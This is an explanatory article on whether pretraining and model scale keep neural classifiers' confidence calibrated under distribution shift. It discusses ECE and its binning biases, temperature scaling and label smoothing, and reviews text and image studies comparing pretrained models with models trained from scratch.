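# Do pretraining and scale keep model confidence calibrated under distribution shift?

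## What does it mean for a model to stay calibrated when the data change?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into kinds of animal. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which give each category a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The model's answer is the category with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hundred images that a classifier labels as dogs at 80% confidence. If the classifier is calibrated, eighty of them contain a dog. The definition also covers language models, which give probabilities for the next word of a text and can therefore give a probability for each answer to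 a multiple-choice question.

People use a model's confidence to decide when to rely on it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a clinic that accepts a model's reading of a scan when confidence is high and passes the rest to a physician. This arrangement fails if the model is often confident and wrong, because no physician looks at those scans.

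The clinic may also buy a new scanner, or start to see patients of a different age. Researchers call any such difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on a distribution shift. Accuracy usually falls under shift, but confidence often falls too little or not at all. Several groups have reported that pretraining a network on a large general dataset before it learns its task, and making the network bigger, both reduce this mismatch. It is hard to tell how much each one helps, partly because calibration is hard to measure.

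### Measuring the gap

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work uses. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1, the probability that its answer is right, given that its confidence is p, equals p. Nobody can check this directly. Confidence is a continuous number, so a finite test set may hold only one prediction at exactly 73.418%, and that prediction is simply right or wrong. The usual way out is to sort predictions into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these differences, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

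ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in the bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

Some papers report ECE as a fraction and others as a percentage, so an ECE of 0.07 is the same as 7 points.

Suppose a model's 1,000 predictions fall into two bins, and a shift then lowers its accuracy but leaves its confidence unchanged.

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy after the shift |
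|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 600 | 90% | 85% | 70% |
| Low confidence | 400 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 78% | 71% | 58% |

On familiar data, the high-confidence bin is off by 5 points and the low-confidence bin by 10. Weighting each gap by the bin's share of the data gives an ECE of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. After the shift, both bins are off by 20 points, so ECE is 20.

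The signed gap is a cruder measure, equal to mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set. Here it starts at 78 − 71 = +7, and the plus sign means the model is overconfident. Under the shift, accuracy falls by 13 points while mean confidence stays the same, so the gap grows to +20. In general, the signed gap grows by the drop in accuracy minus the drop in confidence. If confidence had fallen to 77% and 47% in the two bins, mean confidence would also have dropped by 13 points, and both the signed gap and ECE would have stayed at 7. The model would still be wrong more often than before the shift, but it would be no more overconfident.

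A model stays calibrated when the data change if its confidence still matches its accuracy. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) describe a similar ideal in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They expect accuracy to fall as data move away from the training set, and they want the model's uncertainty to rise as it does, so that anyone using the predictions can take the loss into account.

A model that is underconfident on familiar data can look better calibrated after a shift even if its confidence does not change. For example, if its mean confidence is 60% and its accuracy is 71%, its signed gap is −11 points. If accuracy then falls to 58% while confidence stays the same, the gap becomes +2. An ECE that holds steady or improves under shift is therefore weak evidence that confidence has adjusted, unless the sign of the original gap is known.

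### The Brier score and temperature scaling

ECE doesn't measure whether a model's predictions are useful. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model which returns the overall frequency of each category for every input is perfectly calibrated, even though its predictions don't distinguish one input from another. Many studies therefore add the Brier score, the mean squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, where the true category counts as 1 and every other category as 0. Lower is better, and predicting the true probabilities for each input gives the best score on average.

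The Brier score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty is how unpredictable the outcomes are overall, resolution is how far the model separates easy cases from hard ones, and reliability measures calibration as the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. In the example above, if we score only whether the model's answer was right and give every prediction its bin's mean confidence, the Brier score is 0.182 on familiar data and 0.262 after the shift. Calibration accounts for about 0.035 of that 0.080 rise. Nearly all the rest is because outcomes with a 58% success rate are harder to predict than outcomes with a 71% success rate. A worse Brier score under shift therefore does not by itself show worse calibration, and a model can score better than another purely by being more accurate.

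Temperature scaling is the standard repair for bad calibration. A network computes a raw score z for each category and turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number, T, before that step:

confidence = largest value of exp(z / T) ÷ (sum of exp(z / T) over all categories)

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and lowers confidence; as T grows without limit, every category approaches an equal share. A T below 1 sharpens the probabilities. Dividing by a positive number never changes which score is largest, so the answers and accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this is the only linear adjustment of the scores with that property. They trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used the same parameter in 1958 to test whether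 probability forecasts were calibrated. A chatbot's "temperature" setting is the same operation, except that a user picks T by hand to control how random the generated text is.

Engineers choose the T that makes the true answers most probable on a set of held-out examples, called the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro show that this problem is easy to solve and has a single best solution as long as the model gets at least one of those examples wrong. If it gets none wrong, the fit pushes T to zero and every confidence to 100%, which is a risk when the model is accurate and the calibration set is small.

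Suppose each question in the worked example has two possible answers. The best T on the familiar data is about 1.32, which lowers the two confidences from 90% and 60% to about 84% and 58%, and ECE from 7 points to 3.6. After the shift, the same T lowers ECE from 20 points to about 15.5. T corrects only for the overconfidence present in the familiar data, and the model has no way to lower its confidence further when accuracy drops. Guo and colleagues assumed that calibration and test data come from the same distribution, and Ovadia and colleagues found that the benefit shrinks as the two distributions become more different.

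### The shifts that researchers use as tests

Tian and colleagues formally distinguish covariate shift from concept shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that links input to label stays the same. For example, a blurred photograph of a dog is still labeled "dog". In concept shift, the rule or the set of labels changes. Their examples start from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A corrupted version of CIFAR-10 illustrates covariate shift, and CIFAR-100, which looks similar but has a hundred different classes, illustrates concept shift. Photographs of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in both ways.

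Most calibration research is about covariate shift because, when the right label is not among the model's options, the model cannot be right and there is no accuracy to compare with its confidence. The following kinds of tests recur in this literature.

- Image corruption. ImageNet-C takes pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applies 15 kinds of damage such as blur, pixelation and compression artefacts, each at five severities.
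- Newly collected test sets. For ImageNetV2, researchers gathered 10,000 fresh photographs and followed the original labelling procedure as closely as they could. Nothing is wrong with the pictures; they are merely new.
- A new genre, source or style. A language model that learned to judge sentiment from film reviews might face reviews of kitchen equipment. The image counterpart is PACS, a set of 9,991 images in seven classes that come as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, so that a model can learn from some styles and take its test on another.
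- A new hospital or a new camera. Camelyon17 holds about 456,000 medical images from five hospitals. Wildlife classifiers raise the same difficulty when the photographs come from a camera in a forest that the model has never seen, with different light and a different background.
- A new language, as when a model learns a task from English examples and then has to do it in Swahili.

These tests differ in realism and control. Researchers can apply corruption at set levels of severity and plot calibration against severity, but the damage is synthetic. A new hospital is a real shift, but it is a single change of unknown size. Minderer and colleagues also use two collections that fall between these extremes. ImageNet-R has 30,000 drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs that people classify easily but that were chosen because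 one particular network got them wrong. In their study, the models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ordinary ImageNet pictures also did best on these two collections and on ImageNetV2.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and scale

A network trained from scratch starts with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside it, also called parameters) and learns only from examples of its task. In pretraining, the network first learns from a large general dataset. Fine-tuning then trains it further on the particular task. Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of task examples needed. Guo and colleagues, for example, started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it to recognize 200 bird species with just under 6,000 photographs.

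"Scale" covers both the number of parameters and the amount of pretraining data. The two tend to rise together, because laboratories usually train bigger models on more data. Suppose that under some shift, a network with 900 million parameters, pretrained on 300 million images, keeps its ECE at 5 points, while the ECE of a network with 25 million parameters, pretrained on 1.3 million images, rises to 15. That comparison can't show whether the parameters or the images made the difference. If it was the parameters, users pay for better calibration with every prediction, since bigger models cost more to run. But a small model pretrained on more images would do just as well if the data made the difference.

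To separate the effects of model size and pretraining data, researchers can vary one while holding the other fixed. This is easiest within a model family, a set of models that share an architecture and a training recipe and differ mainly in size. BiT, one of the image families that Minderer and colleagues tested, ranges from 25.5 million to 936.5 million parameters, and they compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. The models with more data had also trained for longer, so the researchers trained another set in which either the number of images or the number of training steps varied while the other stayed fixed. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) also examine size and pretraining data separately in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, which covers 100 pretrained models with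 3 million to 600 million parameters.

Parameter counts are only a rough guide to how much computation a model needs and how strong it is. Two vision transformers in the study by Minderer and colleagues have 86.9 and 88.3 million parameters. The one with fewer parameters needs more computation and is the stronger model because it cuts each picture into smaller patches.

Pretraining also makes it harder to say what counts as a shift. For a network trained from scratch, a shift is a difference from its training set. A pretrained model has also learned from its pretraining data, which may resemble a test set that differs from the fine-tuning data. Naganuma and colleagues left models pretrained on LAION, a web collection of billions of images, out of their main comparison because LAION might contain test images. They note that it does contain pictures much like the sketches in one of their test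 sets. When a pretrained model stays calibrated on a test set that differs from its fine-tuning data, the reason could be that it handles unfamiliar data well or that its pretraining data included similar examples.

### What researchers believed in 2017

Guo and colleagues set the expectations that later work on pretraining and scale had to address. They compared two image networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. LeNet, a 1990s design, has five layers, while their ResNet, then a modern design, has 110. LeNet was wrong on 44.92% of test images and had an ECE of 4.85 points. The ResNet was wrong on 27.83%, but its ECE was 16.53 points. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet was overconfident, with average confidence far above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues contrasted this result with a 2005 finding by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana that neural networks were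 typically well calibrated on two-way classification.

They then varied one feature of a network at a time. Adding layers raised ECE, and so did adding filters per layer, though both tended to reduce the error rate. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network and makes deep networks easier to train, worsened calibration in a six-layer network while slightly improving accuracy. Weakening weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, also worsened calibration.

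Their explanation starts with the training loss, the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the model gives the true label a low probability. Once a big enough network labels almost every training example correctly, training can reduce the loss further only by pushing the probabilities of those correct labels closer to 100%. The network is then nearly as certain about new images, where it is right much less often. While training a 110-layer ResNet, they observed a stretch in which the log-likelihood on test images got worse even as the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network became more accurate while its probabilities became less reliable.

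This suggested that as networks grew, they would become more accurate but their confidence would become less reliable, though Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality. The evidence is also narrower than its reputation suggests. All of it comes from test data of the same kind as the training data, and the depth and width experiments used networks trained from scratch on 45,000 small images. Only two of the image tasks used pretrained networks, which had an ECE of 9.19 on the birds and 4.3 on a similar set of cars. These results are inconclusive about pretraining because there were no versions trained from scratch for comparison. Four years later, Minderer and colleagues found that newer image models broke the pattern.

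Temperature scaling, one part of the 2017 result, did hold up well as a practical method. It reduced the large ResNet's calibration error from 16.53 points to 1.26 and LeNet's from 4.85 to 2.02. Most of the ResNet's error was therefore uniform overconfidence, which a single parameter could correct.

### Where ECE goes wrong

Figures like these are less solid than they look because ECE depends on the bins. Suppose a model gives 500 answers at 80% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and 500 at 70% confidence and gets 80% right. With a separate bin for each set, ECE is 10 points. With one wide bin for both, mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so ECE is zero. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues describe this cancellation in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019). They also note that modern networks put most of their predictions in the highest one or two bins, so the other bins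 are nearly empty and have little effect on the total.

Narrower bins reduce the cancellation, but they hold fewer predictions, so chance variation makes ECE overstate the calibration error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions in a bin, all at 50% confidence. On average 50 will be right, but any one sample might have 46 or 53 or 55, and ECE counts the distance from 50 in either direction. The expected distance is about 4 percentage points, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. At 95% confidence, outcomes vary less and the expected distance is about 1.7 points. With 667 predictions at 50% confidence, it is about 1.5 points.

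Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this spurious error by simulation. They built an artificial, perfectly calibrated model whose confidences were distributed like those of a real ResNet, drew a million samples of 200 predictions each, and computed ECE with 15 bins of equal width, the most common version. The estimates were systematically well above zero. The bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models because chance can only raise the estimate when a bin's true gap is zero. When the true gap is 20 points, chance lowers the estimate about as often as it raises it, so the errors roughly cancel. ECE is therefore least reliable for comparing models that are all fairly well calibrated, and claims about modern pretrained models tend to involve such comparisons.

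The bias in ECE estimates is a worse problem for the question of scale because it depends on accuracy. Minderer and colleagues show this for a version of ECE that squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. The bias of a bin is the variance of the difference between confidence and correctness, divided by the number of predictions in the bin. That variance is largest when the model is right about half the time, and it shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. More accurate models therefore get a lower estimated ECE even if they are no better calibrated, and this advantage grows with the number of bins. Minderer and colleagues demonstrate the effect on BiT models that differ in size, pretraining data and training time. After temperature scaling, the relationship between ECE and classification error is close to linear, but its slope can be positive or negative depending on the number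 of bins, so the same predictions can make more accurate models look either better or worse calibrated.

Distribution shift makes this problem worse because it usually lowers accuracy towards the middle of the range, where the estimator's spurious error is largest. When a nearly calibrated model's ECE rises on a harder test, some of the increase can come from the estimator alone.

Studies differ in how many bins they use and how they draw them. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, a method Roelofs and colleagues found to be less biased. Other studies use 10 bins. An ECE of 3 points in one paper therefore can't be ranked against 5 in another. Even within one paper, small differences mean little. With 15 bins and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of up to about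 1.5 points, so we can't tell whether the ResNet, at 1.26 after temperature scaling, is better calibrated than LeNet, at 2.02. The 12-point difference between them before scaling is far too large for binning to explain. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that ECE values for different models can't be compared at all because their biases differ. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) observes that ECE was nevertheless still the main metric in very recent work.

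Naganuma and colleagues warn that a model that guesses at random or fails to learn can also have a low ECE. For example, a ten-class model that always answers with 10% confidence and is right one time in ten has an ECE of zero. Similarly, if a model's accuracy and confidence both fell to chance under shift, it could stay calibrated but be useless. Naganuma and colleagues therefore advise comparing ECE mainly among models with high accuracy. Minderer and colleagues plot ECE against classification error and look for models that no other model beats on both. When they changed the binning, the ranking by ECE alone sometimes changed, but the set of unbeaten models rarely did.

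## Are pretrained language classifiers better calibrated on new domains than models trained from scratch?

Research on the calibration of text classifiers often starts from *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020), which compares two pretrained models with two smaller ones. The pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa, have about 110 million parameters each. Both are transformers, a type of network that represents each word using all the other words in the passage, and both learned from large amounts of general text by predicting hidden words. The smaller models are DA (Decomposable Attention), with 382,000 parameters, and ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model), with 4 million. Desai and Durrett class both as LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence.

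Each model was trained on one dataset per task, then tested on held-out examples from that dataset and on a second dataset with the same kind of labels.

- Inference. The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The training set, SNLI, consists of sentences derived from image captions. The shifted test, MNLI, covers several genres of spoken and written English.
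- Paraphrase. The model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. It learns from pairs of questions on the website Quora (QQP), and the shifted test is pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB).
- Commonsense reasoning. The model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. The training set is SWAG. The shifted test is HellaSWAG, a harder version whose examples exploit statistical biases in pretrained models.

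The table gives ECE in points, with accuracy in brackets. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and ECE uses ten bins.

| Trained on | Tested on | DA | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 1.02 (84.6%) | 1.33 (88.3%) | 2.54 (90.0%) | 1.93 (91.2%) |
| SNLI | MNLI | 8.79 (57.1%) | 12.78 (60.9%) | 7.03 (73.5%) | 3.62 (78.8%) |
| QQP | QQP | 3.37 (85.9%) | 3.65 (87.8%) | 2.71 (90.3%) | 2.33 (91.1%) |
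| QQP | TwitterPPDB | 9.79 (83.4%) | 8.38 (84.0%) | 8.51 (87.6%) | 9.55 (86.7%) |
| SWAG | SWAG | 5.98 (46.8%) | 7.01 (52.1%) | 2.49 (79.4%) | 1.76 (82.5%) |
| SWAG | HellaSWAG | 40.37 (32.5%) | 19.57 (32.1%) | 12.62 (34.5%) | 11.93 (41.7%) |

On MNLI and HellaSWAG, both pretrained models have a lower ECE than both smaller ones. ESIM's ECE on MNLI is about 3.5 times RoBERTa's. On the tweets, pretraining gives no advantage. ESIM has the lowest ECE, and the four models are within 1.5 points of each other. Desai and Durrett don't report how much the five runs varied, so differences of a point or so could be chance, including the small models' apparent slight advantage on SNLI. With about 4,900 test pairs and ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of up to about 1.8 points.

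### Did confidence fall, or did accuracy hold up?

The pretrained models' lower ECE on shifted data could come from a smaller loss of accuracy or from a larger fall in confidence. Desai and Durrett don't report mean confidence, but their accuracy and ECE figures put limits on it. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, because overconfidence and underconfidence in different bins can cancel in the mean but not in the ECE. DA's mean confidence was therefore at least 83.6% on SNLI and at most 65.9% on MNLI, a fall of at least 17.7 points. The same calculation gives a fall of at least 13.3 points for ESIM and at least 7 for each of the pretrained models.

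These minimums don't show whose confidence fell the most, but they do show that the smaller models became much less confident on MNLI. The smaller models' accuracy also fell much more, by about 27 points each for DA and ESIM, compared with 17 for BERT and 12 for RoBERTa. At least part of pretraining's advantage on MNLI is that accuracy fell less, so confidence didn't have to fall as far to match it.

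The results on tweets fit this explanation. All four models lost between 2.5 and 4.4 points of accuracy, so there was little accuracy loss for pretraining to prevent, and calibration error rose by a similar amount for all of them.

The HellaSWAG results are an exception, and they are the study's best evidence that pretraining makes confidence respond to unfamiliar material. From SWAG to HellaSWAG, BERT lost 45 points of accuracy and RoBERTa 41, far more than the smaller models, yet their expected calibration error (ECE) stayed lower. Their mean confidence must therefore have fallen by at least 30 and 27 points. The mean confidence of DA, one of the smaller models, seems to have risen from at most 53% on SWAG to about 73% on HellaSWAG, if nearly all of its calibration error there is overconfidence.

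However, BERT's 34.5% accuracy is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and a low ECE means less for a model that is close to guessing. The HellaSWAG figures also depend on which examples Desai and Durrett used. They tested on one half of the dataset's development set and reported results for the other half in an appendix. On that other half, BERT's ECE is 2.24 instead of 12.62, and RoBERTa's is 5.71 instead of 11.93. RoBERTa's accuracy there is 59.0%, against 41.7% on the test half. Each half has 5,021 examples, so chance would rarely produce an accuracy difference of more than two or three points, and the halves must contain different kinds of material. Desai and Durrett don't give figures for DA and ESIM on the other half, so we don't know how large the pretrained models' advantage would be on HellaSWAG as a whole.

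### Label smoothing

Desai and Durrett also trained BERT and RoBERTa with label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct answer at 90% instead of 100% and divides the other 10% among the wrong answers. The table shows ECE with and without label smoothing.

| Tested on | BERT, ordinary | BERT, smoothed | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.54 | 7.12 | 1.93 | 6.38 |
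| MNLI (shifted) | 7.03 | 3.74 | 3.62 | 4.50 |
| QQP | 2.71 | 6.33 | 2.33 | 6.11 |
| TwitterPPDB (shifted) | 8.51 | 6.30 | 9.55 | 8.91 |
| SWAG | 2.49 | 10.01 | 1.76 | 8.81 |
| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 12.62 | 5.73 | 11.93 | 2.14 |

RoBERTa's ECE falls from 11.93 to 2.14 on HellaSWAG but rises from 1.76 to 8.81 on SWAG, the in-domain data. Desai and Durrett describe the HellaSWAG figure as 5.8 times lower, though the values in their table give about 5.6.

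Smoothing may have lowered RoBERTa's confidence by about ten points on both datasets, which would explain both changes. Suppose RoBERTa was slightly overconfident on SWAG after ordinary training (a signed gap of +1.8) and underconfident after smoothing (−8.8), with about the same accuracy. Its confidence then fell by 10.6 points. On HellaSWAG, the gap went from +11.9 to +2.1, a fall of 9.8 points, and smoothing would have helped because RoBERTa's overconfidence happened to be about that large. On MNLI, where RoBERTa was off by only 3.6 points after ordinary training, smoothing made its calibration slightly worse. On this reading, smoothing makes models less confident about everything without making them better at telling familiar from unfamiliar text, so whether it helps depends on how large the shift is.

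Temperature scaling fitted on the familiar data, by contrast, brought RoBERTa's ECE below 1 point on all three familiar test sets. On MNLI, it cut ECE from 3.62 to 1.46 for RoBERTa and from 7.03 to 3.61 for BERT. It made little difference on HellaSWAG, where ECE went from 11.93 to 11.22 for RoBERTa and from 12.62 to 12.83 for BERT. The best temperatures on SWAG were 0.99 for BERT and 1.10 for RoBERTa, which barely change the probabilities, while the best on HellaSWAG were 3.61 for BERT and 2.77 for RoBERTa.

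### What changed besides pretraining

Besides being pretrained, BERT and RoBERTa have 27 times as many parameters as ESIM and almost 290 times as many as DA. They also have a different architecture and higher accuracy on all the in-domain data. Any of these differences could affect calibration.

DA and ESIM were also not strictly trained from scratch, because both used GloVe, a published set of pretrained word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). Desai and Durrett's study therefore compares networks that had pretrained representations of single words with networks that were pretrained throughout. The amount of pretraining text alone can't explain BERT's advantage. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, note that GloVe was trained on roughly 840 billion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a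 word) and BERT on roughly 3 billion.

A controlled test would start two copies of one architecture, at the same size, from pretrained and random weights respectively. Researchers would train both on the same examples, tune them with equal care, and test them on the same shifted data. They would report mean confidence as well as ECE to show whether confidence had changed. Accuracy is harder to control for, because pretraining usually raises it and holding it fixed would remove part of the effect. The simplest solution is to report the comparison twice, once with the same training examples for both copies and once with fewer for the pretrained copy, so that the two are equally accurate on familiar data.

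Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, ran the first half of such a test. They trained RoBERTa and T5 (a transformer pretrained to turn one text into another) from both pretrained and random weights, along with an LSTM and two models that rely on word counts. The four tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), the topics of news articles (AG News) and the topics of Yahoo questions, and MNLI. Pretraining lowered ECE on SST-2 and AG News but had negligible benefit on MNLI and Yahoo. It also consistently made the models more confident in their wrong answers.

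Chen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the data. Pretraining raises both accuracy and confidence, so ECE falls only if accuracy rises more, which they found on the simpler datasets. But the simpler datasets also had far fewer training examples (6,920 for SST-2 and 10,000 for AG News) than the harder ones (126,000 for Yahoo and about 373,000 for MNLI). Pretraining may help calibration most when task data are scarce, whatever their difficulty, and this experiment can't tell the two explanations apart.

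The way ECE was measured may also explain part of the SST-2 result. Chen and colleagues report using 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, but SST-2 has only 872 test sentences, or about nine per bin. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated model would by chance have an ECE of about 11 points at 80% confidence and about 6 at 95%. This favours the pretrained model, which is more accurate and more confident. AG News has 7,600 test articles, so the problem is smaller there.

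The experiment compared pretrained and random starting weights only on familiar data. It is strong evidence that pretraining doesn't always improve calibration, but it doesn't show how well calibrated either model is when the data change.

### Models trained from scratch in Danish and Finnish

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, compared pretrained and scratch-trained models under shift, though with different architectures. They trained LSTMs from scratch and fine-tuned versions of BERT that had been pretrained on Danish or Finnish. Their datasets were too small to train a transformer from scratch. The Danish models learned to find names in news text, and their shifted test set consisted of tweets. The Finnish models learned to label parts of speech, and their shifted test set mixed hospital records, online forums, tweets and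 poetry.

Their ECE figures are hard to use because on the Danish tweets they all lie between 16.35 and 17.18, even for a model that labelled only 19% of the words correctly. The adaptive calibration error separates the models better. It uses bins with equal numbers of predictions and covers the probabilities of all the categories, whereas ECE uses only the highest one. The table gives this error in points, averaged over five runs, for four of their models. The ensemble averages the predictions of several LSTMs. Variational BERT estimates uncertainty by averaging several predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, and DDU BERT does so by fitting a statistical model to the network's internal features.

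| Model | Danish news | Danish tweets (shifted) | Finnish, familiar | Finnish, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 16 | 10 | 40 | 38 |
| LSTM ensemble | 18 | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| Variational BERT | 20 | 22 | 14 | 18 |
| DDU BERT | 19 | 21 | 33 | 38 |

On the Danish tweets, both LSTM models have a clearly lower calibration error than both BERTs. The BERTs' errors rose slightly under the shift, while the LSTMs' fell. On the shifted Finnish text, Variational BERT has the lowest error of the four models, but DDU BERT is no better than the plain LSTM. Ulmer and colleagues conclude that BERT models generally have lower calibration errors, but this is not true of the Danish results.

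The Danish result goes against the claim that pretraining protects calibration, but it is limited evidence because the shifted test has only 109 sequences and the plain LSTM was probably underconfident. The LSTM labelled 92% of the words in the tweets correctly, yet it spread its probability so widely that it needed all 19 categories to reach 95% of the total. Low calibration error in such a model doesn't show that its confidence responded to the tweets.

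Ulmer and colleagues also checked whether models were more uncertain about the words they predicted less well. They used a rank correlation, where 1 means that uncertainty and error rank the words in the same order and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation fell from 0.56 on Danish news to 0.25 on tweets for DDU BERT, but only from 0.50 to 0.47 for the LSTM. On shifted Finnish text, DDU BERT remained ahead of the LSTM, at 0.26 against 0.19. They also found that more training data tended to make the pretrained models' uncertainty less informative under shift. They suspect that fine-tuning erases useful features. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) partly supports this, since RoBERTa was well calibrated at predicting hidden words before any fine-tuning.

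### Accuracy and confidence on unfamiliar text

Hendrycks and colleagues studied the two things that determine calibration error under shift, though they didn't measure calibration error itself. The first is how far accuracy falls. They trained classifiers on long film reviews by amateurs (IMDb) and tested them on short ones by professional critics (SST-2). Accuracy fell from 89.9% to 63.7% for an LSTM with pretrained word vectors, from 91.8% to 87.6% for BERT, and from 94.3% to 91.0% for RoBERTa. But under a milder shift, from reviews of American restaurants to reviews of Chinese ones, RoBERTa lost 2.2 points and an LSTM gained 0.4.

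The second question is whether confidence is lower on unfamiliar text. They took classifiers trained on SST-2 and gave them texts that weren't film reviews, such as newsgroup posts and image captions. They then set a confidence threshold that 95% of these texts fell below and counted how many film reviews fell below it too. Averaged over five collections, the share was 85% to 92% for the LSTMs, 63% to 67% for another older type of network, 33% for BERT and 43% for RoBERTa. Random guessing would give 95%. The LSTMs were therefore nearly as confident about the unfamiliar texts as about film reviews, while the pretrained models were noticeably less confident about the unfamiliar texts.

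This result supports the idea that pretraining makes confidence more sensitive to unfamiliar material, as it seemed to on HellaSWAG. However, the test only measures whether confidence is lower on foreign texts than on familiar ones, so a model can pass it and still be far too confident on both.

### When pretrained models fail badly

Under some shifts, pretrained models have larger calibration errors than any Desai and Durrett reported. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on MNLI and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that tests whether models rely on superficial shortcuts, and on ANLI, which people wrote to be hard for models, using a model's responses as they worked.

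| Test set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.5% | 94.9% | 8.35 |
| HANS (shifted) | 55.1% | 92.4% | 37.30 |
| ANLI (shifted) | 31.3% | 85.6% | 54.27 |

Accuracy fell by 55 points from MNLI to ANLI, but confidence fell by only 9. RoBERTa was even worse calibrated, with an ECE of 61.14 on ANLI. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Desai and Durrett, because Chen and colleagues used a different fine-tuning method and different bins, and their RoBERTa already had an ECE of 9.50 on familiar data. The figures still show that pretraining doesn't guarantee that confidence will fall as much as accuracy, especially when the test examples were designed to mislead.

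Calibration can worsen even when the change in input isn't adversarial. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a fine-tuned text model whose calibration error rose from 5.6 to 20.2 points when the input was in capital letters. The paper doesn't include a model trained from scratch for comparison.

Shift can also improve calibration. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on Dynasent, a deliberately difficult set of sentiment examples, and tested it on two sets of easier product reviews. Its accuracy rose from 78.6% to 85.5% and 87.9% respectively, and its ECE fell from 17.10 to 12.48 and 9.30. T5's ECE fell on one set and rose slightly on the other. A model may therefore look robust to shift only because the new test data is easier.

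Pretrained models of similar size can also differ in calibration under shift, possibly because of how they were pretrained. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) compared BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, ELECTRA and DeBERTa on three shifts, including one from SWAG to HellaSWAG, for which they split the data at random. They trained each model six times and used ten bins to measure expected calibration error (ECE). All five models were worse calibrated on the shifted data. ELECTRA had the lowest or nearly the lowest ECE throughout, and XLNet's calibration worsened the most. ELECTRA and XLNet both have about 110 million parameters and were pretrained on about 161 gigabytes of text, so neither size nor the amount of pretraining data explains the difference between them. However, XLNet was trained to predict words in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA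 to detect words that another model had replaced. Xiao and colleagues suspect that XLNet's training task makes it vulnerable to shift, though the two models also differ in architecture.

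## Are pretrained image classifiers better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch?

Most of the text studies compared pretrained models with networks of a different design. With images it is easier to train the same design from both pretrained and random weights, as Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) did with a 40-layer Wide ResNet in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They were responding to a 2018 finding by Kaiming He and colleagues that object detectors trained from scratch for long enough are as accurate as pretrained ones. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that pretraining still improves things that accuracy doesn't measure, including calibration.

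One copy of the network learned each task from scratch, while the other first learned from a low-resolution version of ImageNet and then trained briefly on the task. The tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 of the ImageNet classes. The researchers removed those classes from the pretraining data for Tiny ImageNet. The table shows calibration error in points, using a version of ECE with 100 predictions in each bin.

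| Test set | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.3 | 2.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.0 | 2.9 |

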